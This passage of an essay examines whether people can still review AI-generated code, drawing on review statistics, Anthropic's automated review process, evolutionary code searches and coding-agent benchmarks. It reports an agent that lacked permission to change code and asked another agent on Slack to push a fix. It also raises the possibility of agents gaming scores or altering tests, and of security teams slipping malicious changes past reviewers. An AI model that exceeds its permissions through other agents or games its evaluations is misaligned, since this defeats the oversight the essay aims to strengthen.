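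The median change was 24 lines long, and most changes had one reviewer. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours on them, which works out to about 39 minutes per change, or 37 lines an hour. This estimate is rough because it combines medians, many changes are far longer than 24 lines, and reviewers spend part of the time writing comments.

Reviewers miss more defects when they read faster. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed several hundred small programs that programmers had written and then reviewed themselves. Those who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, and the share fell as reading speed rose. These reviewers already knew the code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who read a single unfamiliar method missed a third of its faults.

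The evidence on how the size of a change affects review is less direct. Sadowski's group cites earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes grew. At Google, the total number of comments rose with size, but it peaked at an average of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines, or one comment per 100 lines. The number of comments is also a poor measure of how many faults reviewers find. Of 44 Google engineers who answered a survey about a recent change, only 2 said the comments had found a bug.

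AI reviewers may have a similar problem with large changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of an automated reviewer it sells, reports that the reviewer raised an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines for the large changes and more than 10 for the small ones. The reviewer may be missing more in large changes, or large changes may contain more routine code with fewer faults.

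### Code volumes at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa (2026), in a note for the evaluator METR, estimated what the eightfold rise in code means for research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that a researcher's effective output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If output has only slightly more than doubled, people now have nearly four times as much code to review for the same amount of research.

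The number of changes has grown even faster. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) and two colleagues at Anthropic report that the number of changes landing in the company's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. A decade earlier, Google, a far larger company, had more than 25,000 developers making and reviewing about 20,000 changes a day.

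Human review became a bottleneck, and Anthropic responded by moving most of the reading to machines. The process for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works like this:

1. Claude runs the tests on its own change, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the work that led to it.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass looks for security flaws.
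3. A classifier estimates the risk and asks for approval from no person, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Employees use the new version before the public gets it, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the process produces working software, but weak evidence that people understand the code, because a team only undoes a change when somebody notices a problem. For example, a reward formula that slightly favours flattery could stay in place for months without crashing anything.

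People seem to have lost some of their understanding of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Large software projects had this problem long before AI, but in most of them a person had at least written each part.

Many Anthropic employees, though not all, think that in late 2025 Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than their colleagues' code, but that it is now about as good. If they are right, the main difficulty is the amount of code rather than the readability of individual lines.

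### How many reviewers a company would need

Suppose that a research system delivers $L$ new lines of code a day, and that each reviewer reads $r$ lines an hour for $h$ hours a day. The number of reviewers needed is

$$R = \frac{L}{r h}$$

If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for six hours a day, they cover 2,400 lines a day. A company whose system delivers 500,000 lines a day would then need about 208 reviewers. A large company could hire that many, but these assumptions are optimistic. Six hours a day is more than ten times what the median Google developer spent on review, and 400 lines an hour is twice the speed at which reviewers in the 2009 study found just over half of the defects.

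| What people read (all illustrative) | Lines to read per day | Lines per reviewer per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at 400 lines an hour for 6 hours | 500,000 | 2,400 | 208 |
| Everything, at 200 lines an hour for 6 hours | 500,000 | 1,200 | 417 |
| Everything, at 400 lines an hour for 2.6 hours a week | 500,000 | 208 | 2,400 |
| Kept changes only, if the search keeps 18% | 90,400 | 2,400 | 38 |
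| Kept changes only, if the search keeps 3.8% | 18,800 | 2,400 | 8 |

The bottom two rows use the share of experiments kept by Karpathy's agent and the share kept by the agents that Ning and colleagues ran. If kept changes are about as long as rejected ones, reading only the kept changes therefore reduces an enormous job to one that a small team can do.

The changes a search keeps are also the right ones to read first. A search keeps whatever scores well, so a change that cheats on the score is more likely to be kept than one that simply fails. But reading only the kept changes misses rejected code, which has already run on the company's computers. If an agent used a failed experiment to copy data or alter the test for later runs, reviewers might never see the code responsible. Catching that requires restricting what experiments can access rather than reading more code.

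Anthropic cannot make this saving, because its 30,000 daily changes include only those that have already landed. If each were only 24 lines long, like a typical change at Google, they would total 720,000 lines a day. At Google's rate of 39 minutes per change, reviewing them would take about 3,250 people working six hours a day. Many of the changes are probably routine, so nobody would want to review every one that carefully, but a person or a program has to decide which ones are routine.

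### Learned programmatic features

Even a single finished program can be too long to review. Poesia and Sampaio (2025) provide the clearest case in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*. They built classifiers without neural networks, using hundreds of short Python functions written by a language model. Each function, which they call a feature, takes an input such as a chess position and returns one number.

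A decision tree combines the features. It asks a series of questions of the form "is this feature below this threshold?", and the answers lead to a prediction. In the more successful of the two methods, the tree and the features grow together:

1. The method finds the branch of the tree that currently accounts for the most error.
2. It shows a language model the questions that lead to that branch, usually with some examples that ended up there, and asks for new features that would tell them apart.
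3. It picks the feature and threshold that best divide the examples, splits the branch in two, and goes back to the start, for up to 1,000 rounds.

Poesia and Sampaio then discard this tree and train a random forest on the features. The forest combines the predictions of 500 trees, each up to 50 questions deep.

Each feature is easy to read. One early chess feature adds up the value of both sides' pieces in 6 lines. A later one takes 51 lines to measure how close each side's pawns are to promotion. It gives a pawn $s$ steps away a value of $1/(1+s)$, with more weight if no enemy pawn can stop it. But one chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of this code. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 125 hours to read 50,000 lines once, or about 21 six-hour days.

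The large amount of code improves accuracy a lot. In the table, the forest on raw input uses only the squares of the board or the pixels of the image, with no written features.

| Task | Best model with written features | Neural network | Forest on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, error in White's estimated chance of winning (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.161 | 0.248 |
| Chess, share of positions in which it picks the best move | 33.5% | 30.3% | 14.5% |
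| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Pictures of clothing, accuracy | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Telling AI-written text from human text, F1 score | 98.8 | 99.0 | not tested |

(The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, supplied the correct answers for chess.)

A developer with plenty of data would still give up a lot of chess-playing ability by choosing the readable version. The chess result looks impressive because the network had 270 million weights and trained on 50 million positions, 250 times as many as the feature models. But the network could still improve with more data. When other researchers trained the same design on 500 million positions, it picked the best move 58.5% of the time, while the feature models gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000. On images, the written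 features barely beat raw pixels.

A person who reads one of these functions learns what it measures, but not whether the model uses it or in which direction. Poesia and Sampaio, for example, trained a model to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs in which most land birds appear in front of land. One feature measures warm colours in the centre of the picture and is described as a cue to the bird's colour. The trained forest ignored features of this kind and relied on vegetation in the background, although a reviewer who read the description would reasonably conclude that the model uses the bird's appearance. The forest correctly classified every land bird on land, but only 84% of those on water.

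The researchers found this using SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential features checked for vegetation. An analyst can rank readable functions by influence, read the top few and see at once what is wrong, whereas the top few units of a neural network often have no clear meaning. SHAP values also showed that the model that detects AI-written text relied on quotation marks. People tended to use either all curly or all straight ones, while AI text often mixed them.

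But the ranking does not make the whole model understandable. The most influential feature for the misclassified bird had a score of only 0.044, which suggests that many features shared the decision. A single chess position can pass through as many as $500 \times 50 = 25{,}000$ comparisons, too many for anyone to follow by reading. Training set every threshold, so the forest is a learned component, even though a program could print it as nested `if` statements. The stricter version of the rule should therefore accept the features but not the forest.

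### Caps on size and small diffs

The obvious remedy is to limit how much code a research system may deliver at once. Google strongly encourages its developers to make small changes, which are better for reviewers for the reasons given above. AI tools tend to make changes larger. The median change grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, according to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. This is another vendor figure, as DX sells tools for measuring developers' work.

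Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the total amount of code. A research system can split 5,000 lines into 100 diffs of 50 lines, and a reviewer who reads them separately may miss how they work together. For example, one diff might add an option to skip a data filter, and another might turn it on a week later. Each looks harmless on its own. The system should therefore have to deliver related diffs as a group, with a statement of what they do together.

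Small code changes can also do serious damage. Anthropic's announcement describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have received quick approval. It would have broken the service's authentication, the check on who is allowed in. The engineer said afterwards they wouldn't have caught it alone.

A cap on the length of the finished program limits the total amount of code people have to review. It matters more in a long search, where programs can grow with each revision. But a program can meet a line limit by becoming denser, so the cap needs to be paired with a test of whether people can understand the code. Otherwise, it will favour programs like FunSearch's c14 over the longer but clearer c12.

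### Fixed interfaces

An interface specifies what a piece of code receives and returns. If the interface is fixed and enforced, a reviewer can tell the limits of what the code could do without reading it. For example, each of Poesia and Sampaio's features receives a chess position and returns one number, so a bad feature can at worst supply a misleading number, as long as the software stops it from opening files or using the network. Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same idea by confining the agent to one file.

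Software has to enforce limits on agents, because instructions may not be enough. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, a deputy head of security at Anthropic, describes an agent that investigated technical incidents but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that a limit on an agent has to cover the other agents it can reach.

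Fixed interfaces can reduce performance. Every chess feature must be computed from the raw position, so no feature can build on another. Poesia and Sampaio name this restriction as a main limitation of their method. Neural networks get much of their power from building features on earlier ones, layer by layer. Allowing features to call one another might make the model more accurate, but to understand one function, a reader would then have to read every function it depends on.

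Interfaces also don't specify what happens when the parts combine. For example, every feature in the bird classifier worked as described, but the model still relied on the wrong information.

### Reading a sample

When people can't read all the code, they can read the parts that matter most. Clinton says some entire codebases at Anthropic require strict human approval. In others, agents can approve changes, and people check a sample of those approvals weighted toward riskier changes. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a similar division, with people reviewing legal questions, security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system.

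As with training data, a random sample is unlikely to catch rare problems. If reviewers read 5% of all changes, a single harmful change has a 5% chance of being read, and there would have to be 14 such changes before reviewers were more likely than not to read at least one. Weighting the sample by risk improves these odds only if the risk estimates are right, because a dangerous change that a classifier rates as routine may get no human review.

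For AI research, a fixed list is probably safer than a classifier for deciding which code people review. A person would review any change to the training data, the loss, the reward or the evaluations, whatever its length. Machines would review most of the code that draws charts or moves files. The list would also miss some serious bugs, such as one in file-handling code that silently drops half of the training data, so people would still need to review a random sample of the rest.

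### Review by other models

Models can read far more code than people can, and they catch faults. After Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In a test on past incidents at claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real gain, but about two-thirds would still have reached users.

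Cost is a lesser problem. Anthropic charges customers an average of $15 to $25 per review. At that price, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower, and thousands of human reviewers would cost more.

A more serious objection is that when the same model writes and reviews code, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. Clinton argues that Anthropic's reviewing agents avoid this because each has a narrow job and its own context. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the independent developer paddo (2026) disagrees, pointing out that all the reviewers in Anthropic's process are Claude and that models tend to repeat their own mistakes. In paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

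paddo's logs also contain 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the other model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. Among the bugs were a refund that the program counted twice and a flaw that let one user read another's files.

The figures are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, one of which accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The figures also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Still, adding a review by a different model is cheap, and the logs are a good reason to try it.

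Extra reviewers also create extra work. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. At Anthropic, one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the company now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. It also turns past incidents into tests for the reviewer, and accepts a new version only if it scores higher. Clinton adds that new reviewers start in a trial mode, with people approving their comments, and that the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Code written to mislead a reviewer is harder to catch than code that is merely faulty.

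AI reviewers are more useful to the readable-code requirement when they show people where to look, for instance by finding the twenty lines in a long diff that change what a grader rewards. Catching bugs, even all of them, would not help people understand the code.

### Reading a specification instead of the code

Formal verification lets people trust code without reading it or relying on a model's judgement. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small, well-tested program called a proof checker confirms each step. The reviewer has to read the specification and trust the checker, but doesn't need to read the code or the proof.

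The difficulty moves to the specification. Take the `keep` function from earlier, which keeps pages longer than a limit and removes duplicates. A first attempt at a specification might be:

1. Every page in the result comes from the input and is longer than the limit.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a filter that throws away all of the training data would pass with a valid proof. The specification needs a second clause:

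2. Every page in the input that is longer than the limit appears in the result.

Now the program cannot lose pages, but it can return one page a thousand times and so give it a thousand times the influence on the model. A third clause closes that gap:

3. No page appears in the result more than once.

The specification still doesn't set the order of the pages, which could matter if the model trains on them in that order. For a seven-line function, then, the specification is about as long as the code and just as easy to get wrong. The method is more useful when the code is much longer than a description of what it has to do. A 3,000-line kernel may only have to produce the same numbers as a plain 20-line version, which a reviewer can read carefully. Even then, the specification has to allow for rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

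There is still no independent standard for proving a reward formula correct. Even when a program has been proved correct, as STOKE's multiplication routine was, the proof does not explain why the program works.

Verification therefore suits the parts of a recipe that are long and whose correct behavior can be specified exactly, such as kernels and file handling. People could then read the parts that have no independent standard of correctness. A company with ten reviewers who each read 200 lines an hour for six hours could cover 12,000 lines of such code a day. A code-only rule could set that number as a limit and hold further changes to data, rewards and evaluations until someone has read the earlier ones. The wait would slow research, and a company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to claim a faster reading speed instead of hiring more reviewers.

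## Checking whether code stays readable over many revisions

Reviewers also have to keep up with changes to code they have already read. A research system may revise one program hundreds of times, and people who understood the tenth version may not understand the two-hundredth, even if every diff between them was small and clear.

Researchers knew about this problem long before language models. In genetic programming, which became popular in the early 1990s, a computer makes random edits to programs, swaps pieces between them and keeps the versions that score best. The programs usually grow much faster than they improve, which researchers call bloat. One explanation is that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search that wanders among equally good programs tends to end at a long one. Another is that useless code protects a program from harmful edits. If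 half of its lines do nothing, half of the random edits do no harm, and more of its descendants survive. A third is that swapping pieces produces many very short programs, which the search discards because they score badly, so the average length of the remaining programs rises.

These explanations assume that edits don't depend on what the code means. Language models edit differently, so their programs won't necessarily bloat for the same reasons, or at all.

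### Growth and churn in 121 searches

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured how programs change during a modern search. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains the full records of 121 runs of 100 steps each, with four open-source search systems and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and the other ten come from a C++ programming contest.

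On the mathematics tasks, the best program at the end of the median run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest problems, which started from much larger programs, both ratios were about 1.0.

This growth is modest, but the number of constants grew faster than the code. The ratio of the medians implies about 28% more constants per line, which is a concern because reviewers often cannot tell why a tuned number has its value.

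Although the search ran for 100 steps, the median final program was only six revisions away from the starting program on the mathematics tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the other steps produced versions that were later abandoned. A reviewer tracing how the final program developed therefore has only a handful of diffs to read, but those revisions account for all of its growth.

Length is an incomplete measure of readability, because an outside library can keep a program short while moving much of its logic into files that the reviewer never opens. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. A person who independently labelled 200 of the edits chose exactly the same labels in 74.5% of cases. Edits that added or removed an outside library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score, more than any other type.

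Revisions also often bring back deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had appeared in an earlier program in the same chain and then been deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but they state in their appendix that the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The typical line came back after five steps, and the share of such lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

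One program, for example, contained the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`, which controls how quickly a search stops accepting moves that worsen its solution. A revision changed the value to 0.99988. The old line came back four steps later, disappeared after another four and returned five steps after that. A reviewer reading the diffs in order would see the same change made and reversed several times without learning which value was better. Software can detect these repeats with a simple text comparison and show reviewers only the net change.

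The edit format may contribute to this. On one contest problem, DeepSeek's reasoning model mostly changed structure when it rewrote the whole program each time. Only 2% of its changed lines brought back an old line with new numbers, compared with 20% when it wrote diffs. Diffs are easier to review, but they may encourage a model to adjust constants. The difference may also be partly due to complete rewrites changing many more lines, which lowers the percentage.

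### Whether a search needs so many revisions

Late revisions often add little that simple tuning could not. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimiser to adjust a few constants in each, usually about six, without changing the programs' structure. With 24 test runs per program, this improved 22 of the 36. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the best program from the end of the same run, 13 did at least as well.

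This favors a code-only rule because, on tasks like these, a developer could stop revising the structure halfway through and tune the numbers instead, which leaves fewer revisions to review. The tuning software also moved each Python program's constants into a named list at the top of the file, so a reader could see which numbers came from a search.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) raises a similar doubt about whole searches. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve, one of the systems in EvoTrace, a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, enough for 500 to 800 generations. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six.

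A program that a model writes in one go has no leftovers from earlier versions. But AlphaEvolve's published results, which probably took a much larger budget, were better than those of both simple methods on five of the nine problems. On one of the five, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the simple methods reached 438.

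### "Holographic Attention"

A longer search at Google DeepMind shows how a program's text can change even when its operations remain fairly ordinary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals while the model processes a request. These probes were meant to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. A trained probe is a learned component, but the code that defines its structure is readable, and AlphaEvolve searched over that code. One run generated and scored about 2,500 candidates.

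The starting program took a weighted average of the evidence from all the tokens in a request. Fairly early, the search found a better idea. If $s_{h,j}$ is the score that detector $h$ gives to token $j$, and $a_h$ is a trained weight, the early program computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_h a_h \max_j s_{h,j}$$

This has a simple explanation. One malicious sentence in a very long document hardly affects an average, but it can still set the maximum.

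The program from the end of the run is more complicated. It calculates two sets of numbers for each token, $P_j$ and $G_j$, and combines them as

$$V_j = P_j \odot \ln(1 + e^{G_j}), \qquad \text{score} = W\,\big[\max_j V_j,\; -\min_j V_j\big]$$

where the square brackets join two lists and $W$ is a set of trained weights. The logarithm is always positive, so it works as a volume control on each entry of $P_j$. The program looks at the lowest values as well as the highest, and its training loss includes two extra penalties.

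Late in the run, strange comments also appeared in the best programs, about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The published pseudocode for the final program contains only gates, maxima, minima and penalties. Comments like these are worse than no comments, because a reviewer may waste hours looking for a concept that isn't in the code.

Kramár and colleagues think one of their prompts probably caused the strange language. In it, they asked for an idea that nobody else would think of and added, "Make it crazy with a capital C." They did not report rerunning the search without that prompt, so this is a plausible guess. If they are right, the language came from that instruction and not from a general tendency of long searches.

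The final program was only slightly better than the early one. On the researchers' main weighted error rate, the starting design scored 3.53%, the early program 2.87% and the final program 2.53%, so about two-thirds of the improvement was already present in the early program. With a weighting that counted missed attacks less heavily, the early and final programs both scored 0.96%.

However, in the main comparison, the final program missed 11.3% of requests disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), while the early program missed 42.3%. A developer concerned about jailbreaks might reasonably choose the final program despite its extra complexity, but could still delete the comments.

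### Code that has to do more each time

In all of these searches, the program's job stayed the same, but a company's training code has to handle new data sources, chips and kinds of task. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when coding agents keep extending their own work.

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages, the agent must extend the tool to support two more programming languages, search by code structure, offer automatic fixes and finally support three further languages. At every stage the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the conversation that produced it. The agent cannot see the tests, and the requirements never specify how to organise the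 program.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two signs of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicates of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

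Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 16, and three functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4. The masses are 160, 20, 20 and 20, so erosion is $160/220 \approx 0.73$. The agent then has to add a feature with four decision points. If it puts them in the large function, which grows to 121 lines and a CC of 20, erosion rises to $220/280 \approx 0.79$. If it writes a separate function of 25 lines with a CC of 5, erosion falls to $160/245 \approx 0.65$.

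The agents mostly made the first choice. Erosion rose between the start and end of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs shows how this happens. Its main function started with 38 lines and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth stage, it had 240 lines, its CC had risen from 13 to 92, and the library was gone. In its place was a pair of branches like this for each of seven options:

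```
if arg == "--data-dir":
    data_dir = next(args)
elif arg.startswith("--data-dir="):
    data_dir = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
```

Every pair is easy to read, and a reviewer who saw only the latest diff might well approve it, but one helper function could have replaced all seven.

The newest models in the test differed a lot. GPT 5.5 had the lowest average erosion and verbosity of all 15 models, at 0.49 and 0.32, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.76 and 0.48. GPT 5.5 also solved the most stages, but only 14.8% of them. A stage counted as solved if the program passed every test, including those for earlier features. Much of the code that Orlanski and colleagues measured was therefore partly wrong as well as untidy. GPT 5.5 also ranks first on the benchmark's leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, with slightly different figures. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

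For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 versions of each. Average erosion was 0.34 in the projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. It grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' code as it did per sampled version in the projects. These growth rates are only roughly comparable, because a stage adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a version of a mature project may change a tiny part of it.

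*Beyond Isolated Tasks* avoids part of this problem by starting from existing projects. In its benchmark, SWE-STEP, agents make a series of changes to six Python projects, following the order in which the changes were originally made. The full set has 168 tasks, with 963 changes in total. Even when the agents' code passed the tests, it had higher cognitive complexity and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than the human developers' code. Poor choices in an agent's own first draft therefore cannot explain all of the decline in SlopCodeBench.

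Neither result shows directly that people found the code harder to understand. Earlier experiments with readers showed that complexity metrics predict reading time better than correct answers. Erosion also only weakly predicted the agents' own difficulties. Its correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.17, compared with 0.50 for the number of lines, and it had almost no correlation with whether the next stage passed its tests.

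### Code that shrank or settled down

Some programs have improved while getting shorter. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. The program receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and decides which engine to fire, if any. The best of three search methods produced programs that landed successfully 40% of the time after about 45 calls to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. After 200 calls, the success rate rose to 70%, and the researchers report that the code shrank from 80 lines to 59.

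The resulting program is easy to explain. It divides the descent into three phases by height. In the top phase, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set speed, and otherwise corrects the tilt. Guo and colleagues suggest that early steps find the main improvements and later ones remove redundant logic. A network with about 10,000 weights, trained with PPO, succeeded 60% of the time, although it earned a higher average reward than the program.

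This is only one task, and the paper's text gives 80 lines for the shorter search while its results table gives 30 to 50. If the table is right, the program grew. The case still shows that 200 calls to a language model don't necessarily produce unwieldy code.

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) ran a large experiment in which language models repeatedly refactored code (reorganised it without changing what it does) to make it more readable. The models made large changes at first, then smaller and smaller ones. With some prompts, the code switched back and forth between a few variants.

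This counts against the idea that every machine revision makes code stranger. But code that has stopped changing may still be hard to read, since a model's revisions may converge on a style that works for the model but not for its readers.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) found a similar pattern when the models were not asked for readable code. The researchers had language models edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, regardless of its effect. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". To track the programs' structure, they replaced the details with blanks, so this instruction became "if a condition holds, do one action, otherwise another".

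In 87% of 150 chains of repeated edits by language models, the programs went through fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. Random edits of the kind used in genetic programming went through about 143, even with a depth limit to stop the programs from growing without bound. A chain that keeps returning to the same few structures can't keep getting bigger, so these language models do not seem to bloat code just by editing it repeatedly. However, the experiment used a tiny artificial language, and some models went through many more structures than others.

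### What separates the cases

| Case | Starting point | Which version survives | Does the job grow? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTrace, mathematics | Smaller programs | Best score | No | 1.33 times as long |
| EvoTrace, contests | Large programs | Best score | No | Almost no growth |
| Gemini probes | A simple program | Best score | No | More complicated, odd comments |
| SlopCodeBench | Nothing | The agent's latest | Yes | Erosion rose in 77% of cases |
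| SWE-STEP | Human-written projects | The agent's latest | Yes | More complex than human work |
| Moon landing | Programs by a language model | Best score | No | 80 lines to 59, by one account |
| Repeated refactoring | Existing code | The latest | No | Settled down |
| Unselected edits | Tiny programs | The latest | No | Returned to the same structures |

Code has to grow when its requirements grow. A program that handles six programming languages has to be longer than a program that handles one, so a rule that penalised all growth would penalise useful work. Erosion and verbosity are more informative than length because they are proportions, not totals, and a well-organised program can grow without raising either. Comparing the agent's change with a person's solution to the same task, as SWE-STEP does, is better still, but a company won't have a human solution for most of its changes.

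Growth ratios depend on a program's starting size. A 1,000-line contest program that grows by 2% gains 20 lines, while a 45-line mathematics program that grows by a third gains 15. The larger program gives a reader more new code to read, even though its percentage growth looks negligible. Large programs may also grow proportionally less because they start with most of what they need.

A search that rewards only the score will keep ten extra lines even if they improve it by only a thousandth. One remedy is to subtract a small amount $c$ for every line, so that a revision adding $n$ lines survives only if it raises the score by more than $cn$. FunSearch mildly favors short programs, which has a similar effect. Like a cap on length, both methods may make programs denser.

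The best evidence on prompts comes from tests that changed only the wording. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, the average number of structures was 140 when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". In SlopCodeBench, a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The lower erosion score was below the average for the human projects, better than one would expect from the benchmark's headline figures.

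The new prompt improved code quality, but GPT 5.5 fully solved only 18 of the 196 stages with it, compared with 29 before, and each stage cost 11% more. The prompt mainly made the agents' initial code cleaner. Quality still tended to decline from stage to stage, except with GPT 5.4, whose code improved. A long project therefore needs regular code cleanup as well as a good initial prompt.

### How far this extends to AI that builds AI

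No published experiment has followed code through many generations of AI systems that build their successors. The winning programs in EvoTrace were typically four to six revisions from the start, and SlopCodeBench stops after eight stages. Gurkan and colleagues studied much longer chains of revisions, but in a toy language and without rewarding performance.

Longer projections depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Suppose that a program grows by a third over its first six revisions, as in the mathematics tasks. If it keeps adding the same number of lines, it will be 4.3 times its original length after 60 revisions. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will be about 17 times as long:

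$$1 + 10 \times 0.33 = 4.3, \qquad 1.33^{10} \approx 17$$

It could also stop growing, as the contest programs did almost from the start. Six revisions are too few to tell these cases apart.

The language models also did not learn from their own searches. In a company that automates its research, each generation of models may train on code written by the last and on rewards for code that works. Shavit's prediction that machine-written code will lose its human style is about this kind of training. A newer model could instead be better at cleaning up an older model's code. Many Anthropic employees have the impression that Claude's code has improved, which fits this more hopeful possibility.

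Improving one optimiser or kernel against a fixed test is probably like an EvoTrace run, so a developer can expect moderate code growth, many tuned constants and a lot of churn. Maintaining a complete training codebase is probably more like SlopCodeBench, where the requirements change and earlier shortcuts make later changes harder. The second job deserves more concern because a small change to the data or the reward can also go unnoticed among many special cases.

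### What to log during a run

A developer does not have to wait for better experiments, because a search can record its own decline. Here is what the log might show for one program, with made-up values:

```
accepted revision              12
lines                         186   (start: 140)
numeric constants              54   (start: 30)
re-added lines           17 of 52
largest function, CC           31   (start: 12)
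score on hidden tests       0.812   (revision 6: 0.809)
readers' correct answers      61%   (revision 6: 84%)
```

The log should count accepted revisions as well as steps, since most steps don't produce one. It should also separate lines that return unchanged from lines that return with different numbers. A rising share of unchanged lines suggests that the search is repeating itself, while changed numbers suggest that it is now mostly tuning constants. The developer can then pause the search, tune the constants of an earlier program and check whether it performs as well as the current one.

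Only hidden tests can show whether added code is worth keeping. In EvoTrace, 9 of 30 contest runs did worse on the contest's private tests even though their public scores had improved. Code that helps only on the public tests gives readers more to work through without making the program more useful.

The developer should track duplication and the complexity of the largest functions after every new feature. An agent can lower its erosion score by splitting a large function arbitrarily, so a reviewer should check how the function was split before accepting the better score. Reviewers should also list any technical term in the comments that nobody on the team recognises. If the agent cannot point to the lines that implement a term, such as "Holographic Attention", they should remove the comment.

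The readers' score is the most direct sign of readability, but it takes the most effort to collect. To reduce that effort, the developer can run a prediction test only when a program becomes the new best or a codebase gains a major feature. Different people should take each test, because someone who studied revision 6 will find revision 12 easier than a newcomer would. The developer should also decide in advance how far the readers' score may fall before the search has to stop. In the example, six more revisions raised the hidden-test score by 0.003 but lowered the readers' score by 23 percentage points, so the search should go back to revision 6.

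## Recovering a readable program after the search

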